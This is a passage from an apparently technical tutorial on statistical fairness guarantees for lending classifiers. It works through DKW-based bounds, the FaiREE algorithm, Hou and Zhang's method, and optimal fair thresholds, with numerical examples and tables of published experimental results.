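So with probability at least 1 − δ, every approval rate in either group is within ε of its sample value, whichever thresholds the lender picks. The two sample rates are equal, and each population rate is at most ε away from them. Therefore

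gap ≤ 2ε = 2√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05, the bound takes these values:

| Calibration cases per group | Largest gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

A lender who wants a bound of 0.05 needs about 3,500 people per group. For 0.01 it needs about 88,000.

The formula contains no term for the model. It is the same as the earlier bound for a single classifier fixed in advance, so letting the lender choose among infinitely many thresholds does not loosen the bound. This is because only the order of the scores matters. If the lender could replace each score by its percentile within the group, and no two people had the same score, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether the score came from a formula with two features or a neural network with billions of parameters. The error in F̂_a therefore depends only on how evenly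 n random numbers fall between 0 and 1.

Within each group, the lender searches only the hypothesis class of rules "approve if the score is above t". This class has a VC dimension of 1, however complex the model behind the score.

Because the bound covers all thresholds at once, the lender can examine every pair with matching sample rates and use the most profitable one. Choosing among models corrected on the same sample raises the bound, because the lender has to add up the models' failure chances, as in the calculation for finite classes. If it corrects twenty models on one calibration sample of 1,000 people per group and keeps the one it likes best, the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.12.

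If the groups have different numbers of calibration cases, each group contributes its own ε to the bound. With 1,000 cases from group 0 and 500 from group 1, the bound is 0.11. With 1,400 and 100, it is 0.19, although the total is still 1,500.

### Calibration without labels

The derivation does not use repayment outcomes, because demographic parity compares only approval rates. The calibration sample can therefore include recent applicants whose loans are still running and people the lender refused.

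*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for classifiers that may pass some cases to a human. The lender specifies the share of each group that the classifier must decide itself, and demographic parity applies to those decisions. The method takes any trained score and an unlabelled sample from each group, and finds the cut-offs for each group by solving a linear program.

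Schreuder and Chzhen's Proposition 5.1 bounds how far the share of cases the classifier decides can be from the share the lender asked for, and how far each group's approval rate can be from the overall approval rate. The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Schreuder and Chzhen call the result "assumption-free" because it depends neither on the true regression function η nor on the quality of the score. The proof treats the score as fixed, so the only randomness comes from the unlabelled sample, and then applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

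The proposition has larger constants than the simple derivation, partly because the classifier has to meet two requirements. If the classifier must decide 90% of cases in each of two groups and δ is 0.05, the bound on the difference in approval rates is 0.98 with 1,000 people per group and 0.30 with 10,000. A more careful version in the appendix gives about half these values. Schreuder and Chzhen advise collecting a sample balanced between the groups, which is easier when nobody has to label it.

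*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as whether a lender refuses an application, offers a small loan or offers a large one. The fairness gap is then the largest difference between the two groups in the rate of any outcome. A single threshold is no longer enough, so the method adds a correction to the estimated probability of each outcome, with opposite signs in the two groups, and selects the outcome with the highest corrected value.

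Denis and colleagues show that, for any estimates of these probabilities, the expected gap is at most the lender's chosen limit plus C/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled cases. The constant C depends on the number of outcomes and the smaller group's share of the population, but not on the model. They also prove a version that holds with high probability. If the uncorrected model is well within the limit, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the gap ends up close to the limit. The constants are again large. With three outcomes and 95% confidence, the smaller group needs about 200,000 unlabelled cases for the theorem to guarantee a gap within 0.1 of the limit.

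A similar result holds for predicted amounts, such as salaries. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) find a person's rank within their group and predict an average of the amounts at that rank in all groups, weighted by group size. Demographic parity here requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. With n unlabelled cases in each of two groups, the largest difference between the distributions is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), for any model and any population. For n = 1,000, this bound is 0.19.

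They also prove that if the groups' calibration samples are the same size, the difference is exactly zero when one averages over all possible samples before comparing the groups. The same reasoning applies to a lender that has 999 calibration scores from each group and approves anyone who beats the 500th highest score in their own group. If there are no ties, a new applicant is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in their group's ranking, so the probability of approval is exactly one half in both groups.

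One calibration sample may set the threshold for group 1 too high and another may set it too low, and the two errors cancel only in this average. A lender who calibrates once and uses the result for a year needs a bound for that particular sample, which (α, δ)-fairness provides.

### Why the calibration sample has to be new

The derivation assumes that the calibration scores are independent draws from the distribution of scores among new applicants. Scores for the training records do not meet this condition, because the model was fitted to those records. In the extreme case, the model memorizes the training records, and its scores for them cannot be used to predict its scores for anyone else.

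Denis and colleagues tested what happens if this condition fails. They generated 5,000 artificial cases with six possible outcomes and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They calibrated one version on separate data and the other on the training data. Over 30 repetitions, the version calibrated on the training data could produce a larger fairness gap than the uncorrected model.

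A lender without spare unlabelled data can set aside part of its training records and ignore their labels. This leaves fewer records for training, which may make the score less accurate.

### Ties and random noise

The lender also has to be able to match the approval rates in the calibration sample. This can be impossible if many people have the same score. Suppose a model gives only three grades, in these proportions:

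| Grade | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

Depending on the threshold, the lender can approve 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of group 0, and 0%, 30%, 60% or 100% of group 1. Unless it approves everybody or nobody, the gap in approval rates is at least 0.10. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality still holds, but more data will not close the gap, because no other pair of thresholds gives equal rates.

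The usual solution is to add a small random number to each score, both in the calibration sample and when deciding new cases. If the noise is smaller than the distance between grades, everyone with an A still ranks above everyone with a B, but people with the same grade are ranked in random order. The lender can then approve 50% of each group by accepting all the As, and two thirds of the Bs in group 1.

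In the proof by Schreuder and Chzhen, the noise ensures that almost surely no two people in a group have the same score. At most two calibration cases in each group can then lie exactly on the boundary between decisions, so the sample rates miss their targets by only about 2/n. Without noise, any number of cases could lie on the boundary.

The noise can be tiny. Denis and colleagues used random numbers between 0 and 0.00001. If scores are spread out smoothly, noise this small affects almost nobody, because it can only change decisions for people whose scores are extremely close to a threshold. But with three grades, chance decides the outcome for everyone in group 1 with a B.

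Random forests are prone to ties because each tree sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same value. Schreuder and Chzhen tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains about 48,000 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by sex. They used 60% of the records for training, 20% without labels for calibration and 20% for testing, and set the classifier to decide 80% to 99% of cases itself.

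Without noise, the corrected random forest did not decide the intended share of cases when that share was near the lower end of the range. It failed to control how often it abstained, but this was not a failure of demographic parity. Adding noise of up to 0.001 fixed the problem and hardly changed accuracy within each group, so Schreuder and Chzhen recommend always adding it. The experiment shows that ties can disrupt a correction even with thousands of calibration cases, but it does not measure how much they would increase the fairness gap.

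Once noise is added to the score, the fairness guarantee requires very little of the model. The memorizing classifier described earlier has a gap of 1 among new applicants because it gives everyone in group 0 a score of 1 and everyone in group 1 a score of 0. After adding noise, the lender can calibrate this score to approve half of each group, and the bound on the gap is the same as for any other model. But because all the applicants in a group had the same original score, the corrected classifier chooses among them at random.

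### When fairness depends on the outcome

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and an unlabelled sample does not show who they are. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, get around this by using the score to estimate the true positive rate. If g(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, a group's true positive rate can be written as

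E[η(X)g(X)] / E[η(X)],

where the averages are over everyone in the group. The denominator is the share of the group that would repay, and the numerator is the share that would repay and get a loan. Neither average requires individual labels, but both require η. Chzhen and colleagues replace η with the trained score and the population averages with averages over the unlabelled sample. They then adjust a single number, which raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, until the estimated true positive rates are as close as possible.

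The estimate can be wrong if the score is wrong. Suppose a group has 500 applicants, half with a score of 0.8 and half with a score of 0.4, and the lender approves only the higher-scoring half. According to the scores, 200 of the approved applicants would repay, out of 300 repayers in the whole group, so the estimated true positive rate is 67%. But if 60% of each half would actually repay, the approved half includes only 150 of the 300 repayers, and the true rate is 50%. A larger unlabelled sample would reduce the sampling noise in the estimate but would not correct this error.

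Chzhen and colleagues therefore assume in their fairness theorem that the score is consistent, meaning that its average distance from η goes to zero as the labelled training sample grows. Under this and some milder conditions, they prove that the expected gap in true positive rates goes to zero as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. They do not give a bound for a particular sample size, because such a bound would depend on how quickly the score approaches η.

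Additional unlabelled data can still help in practice. Chzhen and colleagues trained random forests on a tenth of the Adult data, and the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.06 to 0.04 as they increased the unlabelled sample from nothing to eight tenths of the data. In their main experiments, they used the same records for training and calibration because the datasets were small, and they acknowledge that their theory does not directly justify this.

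*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) bounds the violation of a broad family of constraints by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases grows, and the second is the error in estimating the constraint itself. For demographic parity with a group-aware classifier, the second term essentially disappears, because the constraint involves only the groups' population shares, which are easy to estimate. The term remains for equalized odds, because that constraint involves the probability of each outcome given the features.

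Estimation error also remains for demographic parity if the classifier is group-blind, because the method then has to estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each group. This error can shrink very slowly as the number of labelled records, n, grows. For smooth functions of d features, one standard bound on the error is proportional to n^(−1/(2 + d)) under the weakest smoothness condition it covers. With ten features, halving this bound takes about 4,000 times as many records.

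With a labelled calibration sample, the lender does not need an accurate score. The lender can apply the derivation for demographic parity to repayers alone, choosing thresholds that give equal true positive rates in the calibration sample. The same bound holds for any model, except that n is now the number of repayers instead of applicants. For equalized odds, the lender applies the inequality to both repayers and defaulters in each group, so ln(4/δ) becomes ln(8/δ). The result also covers randomized thresholds, because if every threshold's rate is within ε of its sample value, any average of those rates is also within ε of its sample value.

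Suppose the labelled calibration sample has the same composition as the 1,500 applicants in the running example. With δ = 0.05, the lender gets these bounds if it matches the relevant sample rates:

| Definition | Calibration cases in group 0 | Calibration cases in group 1 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1,000 applicants | 500 applicants | 0.11 |
| Equal opportunity | 800 repayers | 250 repayers | 0.15 |
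| Equalized odds | 800 repayers, 200 defaulters | 250 repayers, 250 defaulters | 0.21 |

The bounds are weaker for equal opportunity and equalized odds because they depend on smaller subgroups. To turn such a bound into a fixed limit on the gap, a lender has to choose its thresholds more cautiously. FaiREE, an algorithm by Puheng Li, James Zou and Linjun Zhang, does this.

Using labels also reintroduces the problem of selective records, because a lender that has outcomes only for past borrowers gets a guarantee only for applicants like them. An unlabelled sample can represent all applicants, but the equal opportunity guarantee then depends on how well the score estimates η for people whose outcomes the lender has never seen.

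## Meeting a set fairness limit with a stated probability

The bounds for a corrected score limit how far the gap among new applicants can be from the gap in the calibration sample. If a regulator or the lender's own policy sets a maximum gap of 0.05, the lender needs (α, δ)-fairness, which means that the gap is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for the sample the lender actually has. A guarantee of "0.05 plus an error that shrinks with more data" does not show that the lender complies, because the gap could still exceed 0.05.

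### A limit compared with a limit plus an error

If the lender chooses thresholds that give a sample gap of exactly α, the population gap is roughly as likely to be above α as below it. A larger sample brings the population gap closer to α, but the chance of a violation stays near one half.

Hou and Zhang write the weaker guarantee as (α + o(1), δ)-fairness, where o(1) is an error that vanishes as the sample grows, and they list several recent methods that offer only this. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for models that predict amounts. The corrected predictor meets its fairness targets in the limit, with an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N) for N unlabelled cases.

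If the lender has a bound on the error, it can turn the weaker guarantee into the stronger one by setting a lower limit on the sample gap. In the running example, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounded the error by 0.15 for equal opportunity. A lender who wants a gap of at most 0.20 can therefore allow a sample gap of 0.05, but it cannot guarantee a gap of 0.10 even with a sample gap of zero. The inequality covers every pair of thresholds at once, including those where the rates are hardest to estimate, so a calculation for one particular pair can give a much smaller bound.

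### How FaiREE tests a pair of thresholds

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, base their algorithm on such a calculation. For equal opportunity, it has four steps:

1. Score the calibration sample and sort the repayers' scores in each group from lowest to highest.
2. Consider pairs of thresholds taken from these lists, such as the 80th lowest score in group 0 and the 25th lowest in group 1. For each pair, compute the probability that the population gap exceeds α.
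3. Keep the pairs for which this probability is at most δ.
4. Estimate the error of each remaining pair and use the one with the lowest estimate.

The second step uses the fact that if n numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the k-th smallest follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose mean is k/(n + 1). The percentiles of n sampled repayers among all repayers in their group are independent and uniform in this way, provided no two scores are equal. So if the lender sets its threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, the share of the group's repayers it will refuse follows this Beta distribution, whatever the model and the population.

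Let B₀ and B₁ be the shares refused in the two groups. The gap in true positive rates is the difference between them, so

P(gap > α) = P(B₁ − B₀ > α) + P(B₀ − B₁ > α), where B_a follows Beta(k_a, n_a + 1 − k_a).

The right-hand side depends only on the ranks, the sample sizes and α. Li and colleagues estimate it with 1,000 draws from the Beta distribution.

In the running example, suppose the calibration sample has 800 repayers from group 0 and 250 from group 1, and the lender wants a gap of at most 0.05 with δ = 0.05. If it approves 720 of the 800, the calculation gives approximately these probabilities:

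| Group 1 repayers approved in the sample | Sample rates in groups 0 and 1 | Chance that the population gap exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 230 of 250 | 90% and 92% | 6% |
| 225 of 250 | 90% and 90% | 2% |
| 220 of 250 | 90% and 88% | 10% |
| 215 of 250 | 90% and 86% | 32% |

Only the second pair passes. In the last row, the sample gap of 0.04 is below the limit, but the chance of a violation is almost one in three.

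In the fourth step, the algorithm estimates a pair's error by finding where each threshold falls among the defaulters' scores. If the second pair is the earlier rule with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is 275 errors in 1,500 cases. The estimate is reliable only if all four combinations of group and outcome are well represented.

These sample sizes allow 200,000 pairs of thresholds. Li and colleagues shorten the list with a formula for the most accurate fair classifier, which links the two groups' thresholds. For each threshold in group 0, they keep only the threshold in group 1 that would be the best match if the score were equal to η. In the example, a threshold of about 0.54 in group 0 is matched with 0.40 in group 1, because moving both thresholds closes the gap with fewer extra errors than moving one. This leaves at most 800 pairs, which may not include the most accurate pair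 if the score is a poor estimate of η.

Tied scores can invalidate the calculation, although Li and colleagues state their bound for any score. In the earlier model with three grades, 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have an A. If the lender applies the demographic parity version of the algorithm with 1,000 calibration cases per group and takes the 450th lowest score in each group, that score is almost certainly a B in both. Only people with an A then get a loan, and the gap is 0.20. Yet under the Beta calculation, the chance of a gap above 0.10 is about 1 in 100,000. Adding noise to the scores solves this problem too.

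### Paying for the choice among candidates

The third step limits the chance of a violation to δ for each pair, but the fourth step uses the data to choose one of the pairs. As with a finite hypothesis class, the chances of a violation add up, so Li and colleagues divide δ by the number of passing pairs, M, in their main theorem. Without the division, their appendix gives a probability of (1 − δ)^M that the final classifier meets the limit, which is less than 1% for δ = 0.05 and M = 100.

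With 100 candidate pairs, each needs a violation probability of at most 0.0005. The pair that approves 90% of repayers in both groups then fails for α = 0.05 and passes only if α is about 0.08 or more. A limit of 0.08 is still well below the 0.15 from the inequality that covers all thresholds.

The shorter list depends on the scores, so to be strictly valid, the division should count every pair that could have entered the list, not just those that did. The full list of passing pairs doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the sample sizes, α and δ, so the lender could write it down before seeing any scores.

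### The minimum sample

With very few repayers in the calibration sample, no pair may pass. Li and colleagues give a minimum number for each group:

n ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − α).

To derive the formula, suppose the lender sets each group's threshold at the highest score among that group's n calibration repayers. The lender will approve more than a share α of a group's repayers only if all n calibration repayers came from the lowest-scoring share 1 − α, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^n. If this happens in neither group, both true positive rates are at most α, so the gap between them is also at most α. The chance of a violation is therefore at most 2(1 − α)^n, and requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

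For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 36 repayers per group. Dividing δ among 100 candidates raises the minimum to 79. The formula also gives minimums for other definitions of fairness, such as predictive equality (equal false positive rates) and equalized accuracy (equal error rates).

| Definition | Cases to count | Formula | Minimum for one candidate | Minimum for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
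| Demographic parity | Applicants in each group | log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) | 36 | 79 |
| Equal opportunity | Repayers in each group | log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) | 36 | 79 |
| Predictive equality | Defaulters in each group | log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) | 36 | 79 |
| Equalized odds | Repayers and defaulters in each group | log(δ/4) / log(1 − α) | 42 | 86 |
| Equalized accuracy | Repayers and defaulters in each group | Depends on the groups' repayment rates | – | – |

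The first three rows have the same numbers but require different amounts of data. In the running example, a sample needs about 108 applicants to include 36 from group 1, and about 216 to include 36 repayers from group 1. Equalized odds requires about 315 applicants, because defaulters in group 0 are the rarest combination of group and outcome. For equalized accuracy, the algorithm works only if α is larger than the difference between the groups' repayment rates. This difference is 0.30 in the example, so the algorithm cannot meet a limit of 0.1.

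The minimum is sufficient, but it is not necessary if there are no ties. In that case, an exact calculation shows that 28 repayers per group are enough for a pair to pass with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Li and colleagues describe the minimum as both necessary and sufficient.

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a lender with the minimum of 36 repayers per group can meet the limit only with thresholds it would not want to use, which either refuse almost everyone who would repay or approve almost everyone. Useful thresholds need more data because the rates are harder to estimate away from 0% and 100%. A single pair of thresholds that approves 90% of repayers in both groups needs about 70 repayers per group, and a pair that approves half of them needs about 190.

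### FaiREE's experiments

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with several other methods, including FairBayes, which Xianli Zeng, Edgar Dobriban and Guang Cheng developed. FairBayes also sets a threshold for each group, using the formula for the most accurate fair classifier, but its guarantee assumes that the population is known.

In the first artificial population, called Model 1, 70% of people belong to group 1. Positive labels make up 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Each person has 60 features, some with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from this population. They also used three real datasets with groups defined by sex: Adult (45,222 records), German Credit (1,000 records) and Compas (5,278 records), which is used to predict whether a person will commit another crime. They randomly split each real dataset into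 training, calibration and test data 500 times.

The table gives the average accuracy and the 95th percentile of the equal opportunity gap across repetitions. This percentile should be at most α if the method meets the fairness limit 95% of the time.

| Data | α | Gap, FairBayes | Gap, FaiREE | Accuracy, FairBayes | Accuracy, FaiREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.08 | 0.265 | 0.073 | 0.663 | 0.621 |
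| Model 1 | 0.12 | 0.297 | 0.115 | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Model 1 | 0.16 | 0.316 | 0.157 | 0.646 | 0.669 |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Adult | 0.14 | 0.153 | 0.124 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.160 | 0.066 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| Compas | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.654 |

FaiREE's 95th percentile gap was below the limit in every case. Li and colleagues do not report which δ they used or whether they divided it by the number of candidates, so the results do not test the theorem exactly. FairBayes's 95th percentile gap was above the limit in every case. FairBayes is not guaranteed to meet the limit in 95% of samples, but on Model 1 with α = 0.08 even its average gap was 0.117.

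On Adult, the stronger guarantee barely reduced accuracy. On Model 1 with the strictest limit, it reduced accuracy by four percentage points. FaiREE's 62.1% there is only about one point better than approving everybody, which needs no data, has no fairness gap and would be right 61% of the time in that population. With a limit of 0.16, FaiREE was more accurate than FairBayes.

The version for equalized odds has to control two gaps, and a strict limit can greatly reduce its accuracy. With α = 0.08, its accuracy on Model 1 was 55.2%, which is worse than approving everybody. On Adult, its accuracy was 84.5% with α = 0.10 but 51.2% with α = 0.07. With α = 0.07, the true positive rates differed by 0.002 on average, which suggests that the only thresholds still allowed approved nearly everyone with a positive label, along with many people without one.

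FaiREE also leaves much of the allowed gap unused. On Model 1 with α = 0.08, its average gap was 0.028. The guarantee makes this unavoidable, because the typical gap has to be well below the limit for the gap to exceed it in only one sample in twenty.

### One adjustable number and a tightened limit

Hou and Zhang, whose second author also worked on FaiREE, take a different approach. They do not test pairs of thresholds separately. Instead, they vary a single number λ and approve an applicant if

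2η̂(x, a) − 1 > λφ̂(x, a).

Here η̂ is the trained score, and φ̂ determines how far and in which direction the correction moves each person's threshold. With λ = 0, the rule approves everyone with a score above 0.5. For equal opportunity with a group-aware classifier, φ̂ is the score divided by the estimated share of the population who are repayers in the applicant's group, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. In the running example, these shares are 800/1,500 and 250/1,500, so the thresholds are

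1 / (2 − λ/0.533) for group 0 and 1 / (2 + λ/0.167) for group 1.

With λ = 0.083, they are 0.54 and 0.40, the same match as in FaiREE's shorter list. Both methods use the formula for the most accurate fair classifier.

The algorithm chooses the sign of λ by checking which group has the higher true positive rate in the calibration sample when λ = 0. It then finds the smallest correction that brings the sample gap down to α − ε, where ε is a safety margin for sampling error. If the uncorrected model already meets this tighter limit, λ stays at zero. For a group-aware classifier, a larger correction generally reduces the gap in the original direction, so the lender can find λ quickly by repeatedly halving a search interval.

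The margin has to cover every value of λ at once. This is possible because the rules form a very simple class, however complex η̂ and φ̂ are. As λ increases, each person's decision changes at most once. Two people's decisions can therefore form at most three of the four possible patterns of approval and refusal, so the class has a VC dimension of at most 1. Hou and Zhang use the looser bound of 2, which is enough for their proof. Because the margin covers the whole class, they do not have to divide δ by the number of candidates.

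They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ_post, the sample gap is within ε of the population gap for every λ, so a sample gap of at most α − ε implies a population gap of at most α. The margin ε is of order √(log(1/δ_post)/n). The fairness theorem for group-aware equal opportunity requires α to be at least 2ε. It also assumes that applicants never fall exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, which the lender can ensure by slightly perturbing the estimates.

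Hou and Zhang split the permitted failure probability δ into δ_init, which covers the chance that the initial estimates of η and φ are inaccurate, and δ_post, which covers the calibration step. A lender with δ = 0.10 could assign 0.05 to each. For a group-aware classifier, the fairness theorem uses only δ_post, because it holds for any initial estimates. The lender needs δ_init for the accuracy guarantee.

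The method also covers equalized odds and more than two groups. In these cases the lender has several numbers to adjust instead of one, and chooses the combination that meets the tightened limit with the fewest errors on the calibration sample. The margin grows with the number of adjustable numbers.

### When the margin exceeds the limit

For equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang's proven margin adds up the following expression for the two groups, where n is the number of repayers from the group in the calibration sample:

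72√(2 log(4e²)/n) + √(log(4/δ_post)/(2n)).

With 1,000 repayers per group and δ_post = 0.05, the margin is 11.9, far above the largest possible gap of 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the lender would need about 57 million repayers per group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest margin and that its order is what matters.

The problem is easy to fix for a group-aware classifier. Each rule in the family sets one threshold per group, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies. It gives a margin with only the second term of the expression, which adds up to 0.09 for 1,000 repayers per group. With the margin calculated this way, the theorem covers a limit of 0.1 if the lender has about 3,500 repayers per group.

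If the margin is larger than α, the tightened limit is negative, so even a sample gap of zero exceeds it. The algorithm then has to look for a rule that reverses the original gap, and the guarantee no longer applies. The lender can collect more calibration data, accept a larger α or δ, or give everybody the same decision. A smaller proven margin may help, but Hou and Zhang show that if α is too small for the sample, any method, including theirs, that guarantees fairness for all the populations they consider will be inaccurate for some of them.

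In their experiments, Hou and Zhang replaced the proven margin with √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of positive labels in the calibration sample. This is about 0.07 in their first simulation, which has 1,000 calibration cases. With only about 120 positive cases in the smaller group, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would require a margin of about 0.20. The experiments therefore test a less cautious version of the algorithm than the one in the theorem.

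They repeated each experiment 100 times with δ = 0.05 and compared their method with the fair plug-in rule, a later method by the team behind FairBayes. The results below are for group-aware classifiers.

| Data | Calibration cases | α | 95th percentile of the gap, Hou and Zhang | 95th percentile of the gap, plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 normally distributed features | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.078 | 0.252 |
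| 5 normally distributed features, groups harder to classify | 500 | 0.08 | 0.121 | 0.262 |
| 10 heavy-tailed features | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.091 | 0.269 |
| Adult | 16,000 | 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.115 |
| Adult | 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.124 | 0.135 |

The method controlled the gap much better than the plug-in rule in the simulations, with a small loss of accuracy. In the first row, its average error was 18.3%, compared with 17.9% for the plug-in rule. But the 95th percentile of the gap exceeded α in 8 of 15 simulated cases (five limits in each of three simulations) and at all four limits on Adult. In the second row, even the reduced margin is about 0.10, which is larger than α.

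Hou and Zhang describe this as approximate control. Some of the excess may be noise, because they measured the gaps on finite test sets and estimated each percentile from 100 runs. The results do not contradict the theorem, since the margin was smaller than the theorem requires, but they show that a lender who shrinks the margin to keep more accuracy can lose the guarantee in practice as well as in theory.

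### Was FaiREE the first?

The guarantees for demographic parity by Denis and colleagues and by Schreuder and Chzhen date from 2021, and Chzhen and colleagues had a similar result for predicted amounts in 2020. Li and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad when they present FaiREE as, to the best of their knowledge, the first fair classification algorithm with a finite-sample and distribution-free guarantee.

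These earlier guarantees allow a gap of up to the limit plus an error of known size, so a lender can subtract the error from the limit in advance. The main difference from FaiREE is the amount of data required. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, the theorem by Denis and colleagues can guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 in this way only if the smaller group has about 480,000 unlabelled cases. FaiREE's calculation requires about 190 cases per group for a single pair of thresholds that approves half of each group, and several hundred if the lender chooses among 100 candidate pairs.

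Testing candidates against a fairness limit predates FaiREE. Li and colleagues note that the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, also generates candidates and then selects among them to control safety and fairness. FaiREE contributes the exact calculation for thresholds taken from sorted scores. This calculation makes it possible to meet a preset limit with a few hundred cases, and it extends to fairness definitions that depend on the outcome.

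## Accuracy after correction: the assumptions return

FaiREE's fairness guarantee holds for any score, but the accuracy of the classifier it produces depends on how close the score is to η, the true probability of repayment. Like Hou and Zhang's algorithm, FaiREE relies on a formula for the most accurate fair classifier that treats η as known. The derivation below gives this formula for a group-aware lender, and the rest of the section works out what happens when an estimate replaces η.

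### The best rule under demographic parity

Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of the population, and let g(x, a) be the probability that a rule approves an applicant with features x in group a. Approving someone who repays with probability η is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing them is a mistake with probability η. Approval instead of refusal therefore lowers the expected number of errors by η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1. To minimize the error, the lender maximizes the total gain

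G(g) = E[(2η(X, A) − 1) g(X, A)].

Demographic parity requires E[g | A = 0] = E[g | A = 1]. With a multiplier λ for this constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(g, λ) = G(g) − λ(E[g | A = 0] − E[g | A = 1]).

Splitting G into the two groups gives

L(g, λ) = p₀E[(2η − 1 − λ/p₀) g | A = 0] + p₁E[(2η − 1 + λ/p₁) g | A = 1].

Each applicant now contributes separately, so the lender maximizes L by approving everyone whose round bracket is positive. That means approving

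- members of group 0 if η > 1/2 + λ/(2p₀),
- members of group 1 if η > 1/2 − λ/(2p₁).

As λ rises, the approval rate falls in group 0 and rises in group 1. If η has a continuous distribution in each group, the two rates change without jumps, so some λ makes them equal.

The resulting rule g* is the most accurate of all fair rules. For any fair rule g, the constraint term is zero, so G(g) = L(g, λ). Since g* maximizes L and is also fair, L(g, λ) ≤ L(g*, λ) = G(g*).

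Suppose, for example, that η is known and that group 0 has 1,400 applicants, with η spread evenly between 0.3 and 1, while group 1 has 700, with η spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 for both groups approves 1,000 people in group 0 (71%) and 200 in group 1 (29%). It makes 615 errors on average, the fewest possible for any classifier.

Group 0 is twice as large, so the formula moves its threshold half as far as group 1's. The approval rates match at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, where the lender approves 800 people in group 0 and 400 in group 1, or 57% of each. The lender now refuses 200 more people in group 0 whose average η is 0.55, which adds 20 errors. It also approves 200 more people in group 1 whose average η is 0.4, which adds 40. These changes bring the total to 675 errors. Closing the gap by lowering only group 1's threshold, to 0.2, would add 90 errors instead of 60.

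The multiplier λ, which is 0.13 here, is the rate at which the share of wrong decisions falls as the lender relaxes parity. Allowing a gap of 0.01 therefore avoids errors in about 0.13 × 0.01 of all decisions, or about three in 2,100. Hou and Zhang give the general formula for a permitted gap α. With α = 0.1, the best thresholds in the example are about 0.58 and 0.35, and the errors fall to 650.

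### The best rule under equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the constraint compares true positive rates, which are averages of g weighted by η. The correction to each bracket is then proportional to η, which gives the thresholds already seen in Hou and Zhang's algorithm:

t₀ = 1 / (2 − θ/P(Y = 1, A = 0)) and t₁ = 1 / (2 + θ/P(Y = 1, A = 1)),

where θ is the number that makes the two true positive rates equal. Chzhen and colleagues proved this in their work on labelled and unlabelled data. Hardt and colleagues had already observed that the best rule can be derived from η, but they gave no explicit threshold.

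The proof needs two conditions. Within each group, η must have a continuous distribution, so that no single value of η belongs to a positive share of people. Each group must also contain a positive share of people with η of at least 1/2. The proof uses this second condition to show that θ lies between −2 and 2. Both conditions hold in the example, where θ is about 0.10.

| Rule | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | Approval rates | True positive rates | Errors in 2,100 |
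|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 71% and 29% | 82% and 49% | 615 |
| Demographic parity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 57% and 57% | 70% and 82% | 675 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.56 | 0.35 | 62% and 50% | 75% and 75% | 646 |

In this population, equal opportunity adds about half as many errors as demographic parity does. Demographic parity also overcorrects the gap in true positive rates, leaving group 1's repayers more likely to get a loan than group 0's.

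If many people share the same η, the same formulas apply, but the lender may have to break ties at random.

### The part of the cost that more data cannot remove

The 60 extra errors under demographic parity would remain even if the lender knew η exactly, so they do not come from a poor score or a small sample. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) calculate this unavoidable increase in errors for any number of groups and outcomes.

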